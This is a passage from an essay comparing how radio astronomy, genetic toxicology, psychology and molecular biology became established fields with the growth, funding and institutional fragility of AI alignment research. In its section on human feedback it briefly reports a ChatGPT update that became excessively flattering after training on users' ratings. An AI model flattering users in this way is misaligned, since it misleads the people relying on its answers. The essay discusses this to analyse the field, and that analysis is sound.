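- It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as jobs, money, prestige and places to publish.
- It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where members can meet possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences and graduate programmes.
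- Its success depends on how well members frame their ideas to fit the concerns of people already in the field.

Status matters in the first proposition because breaking with the mainstream can ruin a career, and an eminent professor is safe enough to take that risk. *R5* (2023), a reader's detailed notes on the paper, adds that a shortage of jobs can breed dissent, but that a movement lasts only if its members eventually get secure academic posts. Framing includes telling a history of the movement and explaining how it differs from its rivals. Frickel and Gross describe the tactics of successful movements as "mundane actions directed at contentious ends", which would include organising a conference session or editing a journal.

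The second and third propositions are close to common sense, since most projects do better with more money and more recruits. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects that Frickel and Gross's paper offers generalisations about favourable conditions, which do not amount to a "general theory", and that it explains little about how those conditions produced change in particular cases. But Frickel and Gross studied both failed and successful movements, which Mullins could not do because his only case was the phage group.

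In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first alignment institutes, published Muehlhauser's interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, evidently out of interest in how movements like its own succeed. Frickel said the theory was still under development as a guide to changing a field. He also warned about the limits of its case-study evidence. A case study describes one instance in rich detail, so by design it doesn't produce general knowledge, and it reveals relatively little about the wider conditions in which movements arise. He wanted explicitly comparative studies to show, for example, whether some kinds of university are more hospitable to movements than others.

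That caution applies to comparing radio astronomy with genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals and other agents damage genes. The two differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate any one cause, but it can show whether there is more than one route to acceptance.

### How astronomers came to accept radio astronomy

Karl Jansky, an electrical engineer at Bell Laboratories, detected radio noise from the Milky Way in 1931, but hardly any astronomers followed it up. Greenstein (1984), in *Optical and radio astronomy in the early years*, gives several reasons. Jansky's aerial could not locate a source precisely, and his signal had no sharp spectral line for measuring speed. He was also an engineer, and Greenstein never met an astronomer who had known him.

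Greenstein was one of the few who tried to explain the noise. In 1937 he and Fred Whipple calculated whether it could be heat from dust at the centre of the galaxy, but they could not get the dust warmer than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, far too cold. So astronomers neglected Jansky's result partly out of snobbery, but also because they had no theory that connected it with anything else they knew. The one person who pursued it in the late 1930s was Grote Reber, an engineer who built a dish in his yard near Chicago. The American Institute of Physics describes him as the world's only radio astronomer for nearly a decade.

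After the war, the former radar physicists in Britain and Australia first found an audience among radio scientists. The International Union of Radio Science (URSI) set up a sub-committee on radio noise from space in 1946 and made it a full commission in 1948. Joseph Pawsey, who led the Sydney group, wanted astronomers to accept the work too. According to NRAO's *Pawsey, an Astronomy Internationalist, Radio Astronomy’s Recognition and Acceptance 1945 to 1960*, a major aim of his 13-month trip abroad in 1947 and 1948 was to meet astronomers of every kind. During the trip, he and others, including Martin Ryle, began calling the subject "radio astronomy". The old names, "cosmic noise" and "solar noise", suggested interference rather than a way of studying the sky.

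The International Astronomical Union (IAU) was slower. Its executive proposed a radio astronomy commission in 1950 and chose Richard Woolley, an optical astronomer at Mount Stromlo near Canberra, as chairman. The commission did little and didn't meet at the union's 1952 assembly. Woolley had asked to resign in 1951. The executive had decided that Pawsey should take over if Woolley insisted, but nobody told Pawsey, who learned of it more than a year later from a French colleague's letter of congratulation. In 1954 Woolley said in a public lecture that at a gathering of astronomers "it was not considered decent to mention radio astronomy".

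In May of that year the Royal Astronomical Society's journal, *Monthly Notices*, turned down a list of reliably known radio sources that Pawsey had submitted for an international committee. The society's council, which optical astronomers dominated, ruled that the journal was not a suitable place for it. Prejudice may have played a part, but the list was weak, because the positions of 21 of its 38 sources were uncertain by about a degree, twice the width of the full Moon. The *Astrophysical Journal* published it in January 1955, and most astronomers ignored it.

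More accurate positions for radio sources did more to change astronomers' minds. In 1951 Graham Smith at Cambridge located four of them accurately enough for optical astronomers to search for them. Walter Baade and Rudolph Minkowski in California then found that one, Cygnus A, was a faint and very distant galaxy, although it is among the brightest radio sources in the sky. Radio telescopes could evidently detect objects in remote parts of the universe, but only optical telescopes could measure how far away they were. Each group now had something the other wanted, which gave radio astronomy what Suchman calls pragmatic legitimacy.

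By the IAU's next assembly, in Dublin in 1955, the commission was a major presence under Pawsey. He told astronomers that radio observations were indispensable but that the subject needed "a blending of radio invention and astronomical insight". Universities eventually produced people with both. Physics World's *Radio astronomy from amateur roots to worldwide groups* describes an uneasy partnership between astronomy and electrical engineering that lasted until universities began to produce fully trained radio astronomers, who then created the large observatories of the 1960s.

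Historians disagree about how much conflict there was between radio and optical astronomers. Edge and Mulkay emphasised the tension, but NRAO replies that they generalised from Britain. It argues that Australia had no powerful optical astronomers to compete with, so cooperation came naturally. That is plausible for Pawsey's own group, but Woolley, the most dismissive astronomer in NRAO's account, worked in Australia.

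The public had fewer doubts about radio astronomy. In the *Popular Science* article *Radio Telescope*, Torrey (1949) imagined a day when a college catalogue would list a three-credit course in the subject. In the early 1960s George McVittie in Illinois was surveying radio sources at 610 MHz, the frequency of television channel 37. The American regulator offered to keep stations within 600 miles off the channel until at least 1968, and to allow none anywhere between midnight and 7 a.m. According to a recollection in Vice's *Why Channel 37 Doesn't Exist*, word then spread that the telescope could listen for little green men on Mars, and so many letters of protest arrived that the regulator gave in. If that is right, the public helped protect the research because people misunderstood its purpose.

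Frickel and Gross's first proposition fits this history badly, because the founders were physicists from outside astronomy who had no particular complaint about it. Their account of framing fits much better. In a 1957 lecture Pawsey called his subject "simply astronomy using radio waves for the observations". He was asking astronomers to accept more data, which is easier than accepting that they had been doing their work wrongly. Radio astronomy may hardly have needed to be a movement outside Britain, since there was so little organised resistance.

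### Genetic toxicology, a specialty built around a hazard

In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson, working in Edinburgh on mustard gas, discovered that chemicals can cause mutations. For the next 25 years geneticists mostly used such chemicals as tools for studying genes. *Chemical Consequences* (Frickel, 2004) describes how some geneticists then came to see the same chemicals as a danger. Substances in pesticides, cosmetics, medicines and preserved food might be damaging people's sperm and egg cells. The damage could pass to later generations, and standard tests for poisons would miss it.

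In 1966, the words "genetic toxicology" meant nothing to biologists. The geneticists founded the Environmental Mutagen Society in early 1969. It had 87 members in June and 452 a year later. By 1976 there were eight more such societies, in North America, Europe and Asia, along with four new journals. That year, Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which required manufacturers to test new chemicals for several effects, including mutation. The law created a market for the specialty's knowledge.

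Frickel concludes that it took a social movement of scientists to create the field. He finds little sign that it was about to appear without deliberate organisation. In the 1960s few laboratories compared their results on chemical mutations, and researchers' networks formed around the organism they studied, such as the fruit fly, rather than around mutation itself. He considers the explanation usually given by members of the field seriously incomplete. They credit the steady build-up of results, new techniques such as the Ames test (a quick test for mutations in bacteria), the leadership of Alexander Hollaender at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and public concern about the environment.

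Their activism took place mainly at work. They ran technical workshops, sat on review committees, edited newsletters and testified to Congress. Many also kept their distance from the environmental movement, which they thought irrational. They had good reason to be careful, because the campaign depended on the trust of basic biologists who disliked being told that their research should serve a cause.

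The movement's effect is harder to judge. *Genes and Environment* dates the American proposals to test pesticides and medicines for mutagenicity to 1969 and 1970, when the society was barely established. Some of the same scientists may have been behind the proposals, but part of the government's interest probably predated the movement. Geneticists also had a financial reason to make the change. Federal support for basic research fell by 10 percent in real terms between 1968 and 1971, and laboratories such as Oak Ridge needed work with more obvious benefits. Concern about funding would have led geneticists to much the same decision as concern about mutagens.

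Genetic toxicology never got the university departments that most specialties want. Its core is in government laboratories, and its members trained in more than thirty disciplines and departments. Frickel calls it an interdiscipline, a field that usually relies on centres and programmes, which are weaker and less stable than the departments through which a discipline controls the training and hiring of its own PhDs. He does not consider genetic toxicology a failed discipline, because its founders deliberately kept its boundaries loose so that people from many fields could join. But this worked because regulators needed the results. Without a legal requirement, loose boundaries might have left nobody responsible for sustaining the specialty.

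The specialty's concerns also changed. Some early members had feared that the society would lose its "genetic thrust" if it took on other environmental hazards. Allen (2005), reviewing Frickel's book, notes that warnings about the gene pool of future generations gradually became rarer and that cancer became the more common concern. Members had largely stopped making the society's founding argument about future generations. Genetic tests are now a routine part of approving drugs and assessing pesticides.

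This history fits all four propositions well, but it is not an independent test of them. Frickel had just finished the book when he and Gross published the theory, so genetic toxicology helped to suggest the propositions.

### Alignment's eminent supporters

Alignment has more eminent support than either of these specialties had at first, and few movements have had leading figures publicly turn against the direction of their own field. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, have both warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. Hinton repeated the warning after winning a Nobel Prize in 2024. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own.

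But the timing doesn't quite match the first proposition, which concerns how movements emerge. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were working on the problem long before Hinton and Bengio spoke out, and Yudkowsky held no university post. Complaints from high-status researchers did more to make alignment respectable than to start it. They also haven't settled the matter, since Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with Hinton and Bengio, thinks their fears are badly mistaken.

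### Papers, centres and courses

Conference papers are the best evidence that neighbouring researchers accept the work, because the main conferences in computer science carry much of the prestige that journals have in other fields. *Whose Safety?* recorded a steep rise in safety papers at these conferences, which suggests that reviewers do not object to the subject. But reviewers judge each paper separately, mostly on its methods, and can approve a clever experiment on a language model without believing that such systems will ever be dangerous.

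University centres are evidence of how administrators view a new specialty. At Carnegie Mellon, CoRe Safe AI has the university's name, its own events and publications, and funding from Coefficient Giving. The outside money makes the centre weaker evidence of administrators' support, because a university risks little by lending its name to a centre someone else pays for, and can let the centre lapse when the grant ends. Frickel's description of interdisciplines fits this case almost word for word.

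Harvard offered a graduate computer science course in AI safety in the autumn of 2025, taught by Boaz Barak, a theorist who had also worked at OpenAI. A single interested professor can start such a course, but it can stop when that professor goes on sabbatical. A degree takes a much larger commitment, since a university has to recruit students every year and find people to teach them. Students who want a doctorate in alignment normally take it in computer science and need to find a sympathetic supervisor. Genetic toxicologists managed in much the same way, so the shortage of alignment degrees doesn't mean that universities have rejected the subject.

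Journals matter less than they did in 1970, but where researchers publish can still hold back their careers. Much of the discussion about alignment takes place on web forums, and a hiring committee in philosophy or computer science is unlikely to give a forum post much weight, however good it is. Some of the work has moved to venues that committees recognise. For example, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's article on the definition of AI safety appeared in the established journal *Philosophical Studies*.

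Alignment most easily satisfies the third proposition, on meeting recruits. Student groups, short workshops and mentored programmes such as MATS and SPAR reach thousands of people. Most of these operate outside the ordinary work of departments, however, and Frickel and Gross particularly emphasized laboratories and departments with graduate programmes. Like a reading group, an adviser who works on alignment can introduce a student to the movement, but the adviser can also approve the student's thesis.

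### Framing the work for computer scientists

Like Pawsey, the CoRe Safe AI centre offers researchers in related areas an addition to their work. It presents its conceptual work as a complement to experiments on language models, which it calls "an important advance for the field", and it does not accuse anyone of recklessness.

This framing probably suits a university where, by one student's account, people don't much like talk of imminent catastrophe. But if it leads researchers to see alignment as one interesting topic among many, they will have no particular reason to choose it. The geneticists of 1969 spoke of an emergency, and their society grew fivefold in a year. They could speak that way partly because they were established geneticists describing a hazard in terms that other geneticists already used.

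### When a method succeeds and its purpose fades

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is alignment's most widely accepted result. After alignment researchers published it in 2017, OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions, and it became a standard step in building chatbots. In the dataset of the field's history described earlier, preprints on the method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The dataset's compiler concludes that the method spread so far because it stopped being a safety topic.

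The count depends partly on which terms are in fashion, but the growth is too large for that to explain much of it. The size of the field also depends heavily on which work counts as alignment. The 1,777 preprints outnumber all the safety papers that *Whose Safety?* found at conferences in the same year, so counting them all as alignment would make the field far larger. The two numbers are not directly comparable, though, because preprints are easier to publish than conference papers.

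There is a good case that this is success. Developers all over the world now train their models on people's judgements. Nobody had to persuade them that AI might be dangerous, because they adopted the method to make better products. Its pragmatic legitimacy therefore does not depend on anyone's moral concern. Radio astronomers hoped for something similar. At the IAU's assembly in Moscow in 1958, Pawsey predicted that other commissions would gradually absorb radio observations and that his own might narrow to problems peculiar to radio techniques. Edge and Mulkay called this a "professional vanishing trick". Other commissions did absorb radio observations, but Pawsey's commission survives under a new name and, according to NRAO, is still one of the union's larger ones.

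Those who see dilution can point out that people can adopt a method without its original purpose. A company that trains a model on customers' reactions may teach it to please them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had become excessively flattering, and explained that it had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The method also depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which they can't do when they can't check a system's work. Managers who see chatbots behave well may conclude that the problem is solved. By making language models more useful, the method increased the commercial pressure to build stronger ones.

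Genetic toxicology suggests that such dilution does harm when the new work does not also serve the original goal. A regulator who keeps a mutagen off the market because it might cause cancer also protects sperm and egg cells from it, so the original goal benefits even if no one mentions it. But using human feedback to train a model to give answers that people like is a different task from supervising a system whose answers they cannot judge, and progress on the first may contribute little to the second. The argument that the original goal was diluted therefore seems stronger for human feedback, though the method did give researchers working models on which to study the harder problem.

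### What the changes of name mean

The British and American government institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and some people in the field took this as a sign that governments were abandoning safety. The British government said the new word in its institute's name, "security", reflected a focus on crime and national security. But the British institute launched its Alignment Project after the change, and its staff still study oversight methods such as debate. "Security" may just be easier for a government to defend. The American name is less reassuring because it includes standards and innovation but no hazard.

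An organisation's name is poor evidence of what it does. Members of the Environmental Mutagen Society turned their attention to cancer without renaming the society, and the British institute continued its alignment work after changing its name. The dataset's compiler also counts Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving as part of the retreat from "safety", although the foundation's name never included the word.

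A more useful test is whether people still work on the original problem, under any name. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. By then OpenAI routinely used human feedback in its products.

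## How money, posts and doctoral students keep a group alive

For a specialty to outlast its first projects, some members need salaries that continue from one project to the next, and some need the right to supervise doctoral students. A professor with a permanent post has both. A researcher on a three-year grant can hire assistants but often can't promise a new student support to the end of the degree. OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI systems lasted ten months, while a doctorate usually takes several years.

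Suppose a professor works for 30 years and takes on a new doctoral student every two years, for a total of 15. If one in five stays in the specialty and gets a post with students of their own, each professor leaves three successors on average. If only one in twenty does, the average is 0.75, and the specialty shrinks with every generation even though its laboratories are full. To avoid shrinking, a specialty needs an average of at least one successor per professor, the same threshold as for R0 in the epidemic models of how Feynman diagrams spread.

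### Why psychology took hold in Germany

Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, argued that the ideas behind experimental psychology had long been available in several countries, but grew into a discipline only where people could make a new kind of career out of them. To show this, they sorted the psychologists named in five histories of the subject by who had taught them. A forerunner, such as Francis Galton in England, did relevant work but had no students who became psychologists. A founder had such students but had not studied under a psychologist. Followers were the founders' students and assistants, along with later generations trained in the same way.

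| Country | Psychologists | Period | Who taught or influenced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 32 | 1800–1910 | Five founders, of whom Wilhelm Wundt had the most followers |
| United States | 37 | 1800–1910 | Mostly the German founders, especially Wundt |
| France | 10 | 1800–1940 | Three had no psychologist as a teacher, and left four notable followers between them |
| Britain | 9 | 1800–1940 | Mostly Wundt and another German founder, G. E. Müller |

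The French and British lists are much shorter even though they cover thirty more years, so the difference is probably real. But the conclusion follows partly from how a founder is defined. Gustav Fechner's experiments on sensation influenced several of the five, yet he does not count as a founder because he had no school. Historians are also more likely to remember people whose students wrote the textbooks.

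Ben-David and Collins start their explanation with the job market. German universities created 15 chairs of physiology between 1850 and 1864 and gave them to men of about the same age, who held them for decades. Wundt, a physiologist, spent 17 years as a lecturer without a chair and failed to get the one at Heidelberg in 1871. He took a chair of philosophy at Zurich in 1874 and another at Leipzig in 1875, where he opened his laboratory in 1879. Philosophy had less prestige than physiology at the time, but Wundt could keep his standing as a scientist by doing experiments on philosophical questions. Ben-David and Collins use the term "role hybridisation" for moving to a field of lower status and applying the old field's methods to the new field's subject, which creates a new occupation.

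People in Britain and France were not in this position. In Britain a man could win a reputation in philosophy without a university post, as Herbert Spencer and John Stuart Mill did. In France the Collège de France created research chairs for distinguished individuals, who had little opportunity to train successors there. Théodule Ribot received such a chair in experimental psychology but did not found a school.

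The evidence on career prospects is mixed. Of those who qualified as lecturers in German medical faculties in the 1870s, 24 percent never rose any higher, compared with 14 percent in the philosophical faculties, but each faculty covered many subjects. Ben-David and Collins's count for physiology and philosophy alone suggests that prospects were better in physiology. In 1873, the year before Wundt moved, physiology had 19 full professors and only 4 people in the ranks below them, while philosophy had 40 and 37. Perhaps ambitious physiologists had already given up on chairs that would not fall vacant for years. Physiology was the more crowded subject by 1900, but that was too late to influence Wundt.

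Ash (1980), in *Academic Politics in the History of Science*, doubts that the theory fits anyone except Wundt. The other four founders were already philosophers, so they had not moved to a field of lower status. Ash also shows that German psychology offered few posts. Of the 17 assistants Wundt had employed by 1909, five ended up teaching at Leipzig, four went abroad, only three obtained permanent posts at other German-speaking universities, and five apparently left psychology. Friedrich Schumann worked as an assistant in Göttingen and Berlin for nearly twenty years and needed a stipend on top of his salary for much of that time.

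Germany had ten psychological institutes at public universities by the end of the nineteenth century, according to *From Science to Therapy*, but their directors usually held chairs of philosophy. Experimental psychologists thus relied on another discipline's posts, and 107 philosophers signed a declaration in 1913 against giving them any more of these chairs.

Wundt's students found more openings in the United States than in Germany, where he taught. The first American graduate school opened in 1876, and his American students came home to universities that were setting up laboratories. *Do Half of America's Psychologists Descend from WUNDT?* traced the academic ancestry of 55 members of one psychology faculty and found that 27 of the lines led back to Wundt. Such family trees exaggerate one person's influence, because they usually follow only one adviser per person and end in a period when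 there were few advisers.

### Invariant theory and its missing successors

Invariant theory was a leading branch of algebra in the late nineteenth century but had few specialists left by the middle of the twentieth. An invariant is a combination of a formula's coefficients that stays essentially the same when the coordinates change. For example, replacing x with px + qy and y with rx + sy in the formula ax² + 2bxy + cy² changes the coefficients a, b and c, but it multiplies ac − b² by (ps − qr)², which depends only on the change of coordinates.

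Arthur Cayley and James Joseph Sylvester developed invariant theory in Britain. Its main problem was to find, for a given formula, a smallest set of invariants from which all the others could be built. Paul Gordan proved in 1868 that a finite set is always enough for formulas in two variables. In 1890 David Hilbert proved the same for any number of variables, without showing how to find the set. Mathematicians often say that Hilbert killed the theory by solving its central problem.

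The sociologist Charles Fisher disagreed, arguing in "The Death of a Mathematical Theory" (1966) that the theory faded because its practitioners left too few students to continue it. In "The Last Invariant Theorists" (1967), he examined the careers of the specialists in Britain, the United States and Germany. Cayley taught at Cambridge, where students prepared for a demanding examination and few stayed on for research. Sylvester trained researchers at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, but returned to England after seven years. Gordan's best-known doctoral student, Emmy Noether, wrote her thesis on invariants and later turned to abstract algebra.

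Fisher points out that a field can outlive its central problem. Kurt Gödel proved that Hilbert's plan to show that mathematics was consistent and complete could not succeed, yet Hilbert and others kept working on mathematical logic because it had many other open questions. Mathematicians disagreed about whether invariant theory was important or merely laborious, and Fisher thought such arguments end only when one of the groups disappears. Succession is also difficult in mathematics because a new professor may work on something completely different from the last one, whereas a new professor of physics is fairly likely to work on similar problems.

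The shortage of students could be a symptom as well as a cause. Good students avoid a subject if they think someone has already solved its best problem, and Hilbert himself moved on after 1893. A fair test would compare invariant theory with another branch of algebra that lost its main problem but had plenty of doctoral students. It was also premature to call invariant theory dead. In 1965, the year before Fisher's first paper, David Mumford published *Geometric Invariant Theory*, which drew on Hilbert's work to solve problems in modern geometry. Mathematicians could still use Hilbert's proofs after seventy years because they were in print, whereas a laboratory technique that people learn only from one another probably would not survive that long without use.

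### What Rockefeller money bought

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, became director of natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932 and put much of its money into biology that used the tools of physics and chemistry. In 1938 he named this work "molecular biology". Olby describes Weaver's idea of the field as interdisciplinary and centred on instruments that could reveal ever finer details of the cell.

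The foundation paid for equipment, assistants and fellowships. It supported William Astbury's X-ray studies of proteins at Leeds, Linus Pauling's work on the structure of molecules at Caltech, and the ultracentrifuge in Uppsala, which separates large molecules by spinning them. Max Delbrück first came to Caltech on one of the foundation's fellowships. The historian Lily Kay estimated that the foundation spent about $25 million on molecular biology in the United States between 1932 and 1959.

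Historians disagree about how far this money steered the science. Robert Kohler portrayed Weaver as an active manager who worked closely with the scientists he supported. Kay went further, arguing in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that the foundation's interest in controlling human behaviour shaped the whole programme. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the foundation deserved less credit than it usually got. In her view, it favoured moving established physical techniques into biology over supporting new biological ideas, and it turned down a plan for an institute at Cambridge around the biochemist Joseph Needham. Several historians published replies.

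Olby's history suggests a limit to how far Weaver could steer the field. What he named in 1938 was broad, but the field that flourished after 1953 was much narrower, concerned mainly with how genes specify proteins. Weaver did not plan that change. He probably had more influence over who could afford to continue, and with which instruments, than over what they found. Needham's failed plan shows that this was still a great deal of influence.

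### Twelve posts in Wisconsin

Foundation grants could buy an instrument or a few years of someone's time, but a university had to supply permanent posts. The University of Wisconsin in Madison did so after losing its best-known geneticist, Joshua Lederberg, who had shown that bacteria can exchange genes. He won a Nobel Prize in 1958 and left for Stanford the next spring. Halvorson (2007), one of the people responsible for the new posts, tells the story in *Development of molecular biology at the University of Wisconsin, Madison*.

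When news of the resignation arrived, Harlyn Halvorson, a bacteriologist whom Lederberg had helped recruit, phoned the university's president, Conrad Elvehjem, late on a Friday afternoon. He proposed replacing Lederberg with a group. The university had no empty building, so he suggested that the biology departments devote their new appointments to molecular biology for the next few years. A committee met the next morning, and Elvehjem authorised 12 posts. The graduate school would bring candidates to campus, and the committee would then decide which department each should join.

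The recruits went to genetics, biochemistry, oncology, zoology and other departments. They included Gobind Khorana and Howard Temin, who both later won Nobel Prizes. In 1960 a group of professors asked for an interdisciplinary doctorate in molecular biology, with examinations run by a committee from several departments. So the new specialty had permanent posts and its own doctoral students several years before it had a building.

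The building was harder to get. Halvorson and the biochemist Robert Bock asked the National Science Foundation for $1,957,500 in 1961. Half of the foundation's visiting reviewers liked the idea of an interdisciplinary laboratory, but the other half thought it threatened the existing departments and should be stopped at once. The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which managed the university's patents, eventually paid half the construction cost. In 1965 the builders' bids came in too high, and Halvorson and Bock had 24 hours to find savings. They kept the top floor, the obvious cut, because redesigning the building without it would have cost more. That floor included a tea room where scientists from different disciplines could meet. The final budget was $2,382,341, and researchers moved in during November 1966. According to the website of Bock Labs, as the building is now called, it became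 the home of the graduate programmes.

Elvehjem died in 1962, and Halvorson left for Brandeis University in 1971. Halvorson lists ten people who joined Wisconsin's effort and later moved elsewhere, including himself and Khorana. The programme survived because its posts belonged to several departments, which could hire replacements. The patent money also helped, because researchers turned down by their departments could ask the graduate school, which distributed it.

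Halvorson took part in the effort, so he had reason to remember it as a success, and he does not compare it with a university that tried the same thing and failed. The timing was also very favourable, because American universities were expanding quickly around 1960, and it is much easier to give a new specialty 12 posts when nobody else has to lose any.

### Who has paid for alignment

Alignment's main private funder has been Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose money comes mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the dataset of 323 events in the field's history, the foundation's spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, and peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. Much of the jump in 2017 came from a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, so a large yearly total doesn't necessarily mean that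 many groups received money.

The dataset's largest entries mostly agree with what the funders announced, once converted into dollars:

| Funder and purpose | Dataset | Funder's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (2016) | $5.6 million | $5,555,550 |
| Open Philanthropy, OpenAI (2017) | $30 million | $30 million over three years |
| Open Philanthropy, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University (2019) | $55 million | $55 million over five years |
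| Britain's research agency ARIA, Safeguarded AI programme | $74 million | £59 million |
| Canada, AI safety institute | $36.5 million | C$50 million |
| Australia, AI safety institute | $19.7 million | A$29.9 million |

The totals are less reliable than these entries. The dataset's individually listed grants come to about $764 million, and subtracting the amounts for the other periods leaves only about $59 million for 2020 and 2021. But Open Philanthropy's total for technical safety in 2021 alone was $81.7 million. The list must therefore leave out many grants, and private donors probably provide more of the field's money than it shows.

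The collapse of the FTX Future Fund showed the risk of relying on a few rich donors. The fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, opened in February 2022. By August it had made $18.7 million in identifiable grants to AI safety, and the dataset's compiler estimates the true figure at about $32 million. The exchange went bankrupt that November. Promised grants went unpaid, and some recipients had to return money they had already received. At $200,000 per person, $32 million would have covered 160 people for a year, at a time when the whole field had perhaps 400.

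Redwood Research shows how a second funder helps. The dataset records $6.6 million from FTX to Redwood in July 2022, and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy the same year. Open Philanthropy gave it another $5.3 million in 2023, and Redwood is still active. A group with only FTX's promise would have had to find a new funder within weeks, while all the others in that position were looking too.

Governments have since become large funders. The dataset's entries for Britain, Canada, Australia and the American National Science Foundation add up to about $309 million, or 40 percent of the listed total. The compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That may be true of new commitments, but the government and philanthropic figures are not directly comparable. The largest entry, $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute, is mainly the institute's own budget, which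 pays civil servants. The American entry of $20 million includes money from Open Philanthropy. Some of the total pays for university research, including through the UK-led Alignment Project, but very little has created permanent university posts.

Investors have put roughly another $268 million of venture capital into safety start-ups. They want a return, so this money suits work that customers will pay for, such as testing and security. It is unlikely to support a doctoral student studying systems that do not exist yet.

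### How Oxford closed its institute

More money would not have saved Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on successful hiring. According to the closing statement on the institute's website, the institute then met growing administrative obstacles within its host, the Faculty of Philosophy. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

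In a much shorter account, Oxford said the closure resulted from its regular consideration of how best to organise research. It acknowledged the institute's important contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work.

The two accounts don't contradict each other, but neither explains why the faculty imposed the freeze. Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute for many years and wrote its final report, blamed rigid rules and slow decisions there, but also admitted that the institute had put too little effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. Some press coverage mentioned a racist email from the 1990s for which the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, had apologised in January 2023. The email may have lost the institute some goodwill at the end, but the freeze began more than two years before the apology.

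The institute needed the faculty's permission to employ people but did nothing essential for the faculty. It taught no undergraduate degree, and its doctoral students belonged to departments. A philosophy faculty can't easily stop teaching ethics, because students have enrolled to study it. Wisconsin's molecular biologists had that kind of protection because they taught in the departments that employed them.

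Some of the institute's work continued because its AI governance group had already left to become an independent nonprofit in 2021, during the freeze. At Oxford, the group had the university's name and access to its students but could not hire. Leaving allowed it to hire, but it then had to raise all its own money.

### When companies close their teams

A company can close a team much faster than a university can close an institute. When OpenAI's team on highly capable systems lost its two leaders in May 2024, the company moved the remaining work to other researchers within days. Jan Leike, one of the two, wrote when he left that the team had been struggling to get computing power. He joined Anthropic the same month to work on much the same problems. That October, when Miles Brundage left OpenAI, the company disbanded the team he led, which advised on preparing for very capable AI. Meta had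 broken up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to product groups.

When an alignment team closed in 2024, its members could generally continue their careers elsewhere, because several companies and nonprofits wanted alignment researchers. They had more options than Oxford's philosophers, but a researcher who changes companies leaves behind code, computing power and access to unreleased models, and may have to abandon a half-finished project.

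Companies also rely on universities to train their researchers. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside work on the same problem, including one-year fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students. The fellowships helped only students who already had a supervisor, and covered only part of a doctorate.

### Surviving a loss

A subject can benefit even when a group working on it loses its leader. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) covers the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After these deaths, the scientists' collaborators published much less in the subfields, while outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge these leaders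 during their lifetimes.

This fits an old worry about research groups built around one master. Servos (1993), in *Research Schools and Their Histories*, recalls that the chemist August Kekulé turned down an assistantship with his teacher Justus Liebig, and later told others to free themselves from "the spirit of the school". But the life sciences are huge, with thousands of outsiders who have their own laboratories and salaries. When a small specialty loses a leader, there may be nobody outside the group able to take over, which is roughly what Fisher thought had happened to invariant theory.

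A group needs different protection against losing a funder, a leader or a host. If a funder disappears, the group needs a second one, or members whose salaries don't come from grants. If a leader leaves, it needs someone else who knows the methods and can supervise the students. The phage group had such a person in Robert Edgar when Delbrück turned to fungi. Losing a host is the hardest, because the host usually controls the posts, so the group survives only if its members can take their work elsewhere and find jobs there.

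By this standard, many university alignment groups could survive the loss of a grant more easily than the loss of their professor. Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and David Bau at Northeastern hold faculty posts, so if they lost a grant, their groups would shrink but still have a supervisor. If either of them left, the university might give the post to someone in another area of computer science, and the students would have to move or change subject. A second alignment professor, ideally in another department, would protect the group against this and cost far less than Wisconsin's 12 posts and new building.

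## How a specialty takes hold in a new country

When a group loses its host, its members can sometimes move to another university in the same country, where they already know the funders, degrees and job titles. A country that has never had the specialty may have no funders, degrees or job titles for it. Someone with the skill has to return or move there, find an institution that will take them in, fit the work to what local colleagues and patrons care about, and train people who stay. Several European countries took up molecular biology at about the same time after the Second World War, and comparing them shows how differently this process can go.

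The historian Bruno Strasser's *Institutionalizing molecular biology in post-war Europe* dates the field's first institutes in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland to around 1960, about thirty years after its intellectual beginnings, and links them to postwar economic reconstruction. Money therefore helps explain when the institutes appeared, but it explains much less about what they did.

### Cambridge, Paris and Geneva

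| | Cambridge | Paris | Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came from abroad | Max Perutz from Vienna, and later James Watson with phage genetics | Genetics, which Jacques Monod met at Caltech | Phage genetics, which Jean Weigle learned at Caltech |
| Local strength | X-ray studies of crystals | Microbiology | Physics and electron microscopes |
| Main patrons | The Medical Research Council | The Rothschild family, then the French state | Swiss national research funds |
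| Relation to the university | Left the physics department for a separate laboratory | Began at a private institute, then gained a second home in the science faculty | Grew up inside the university |

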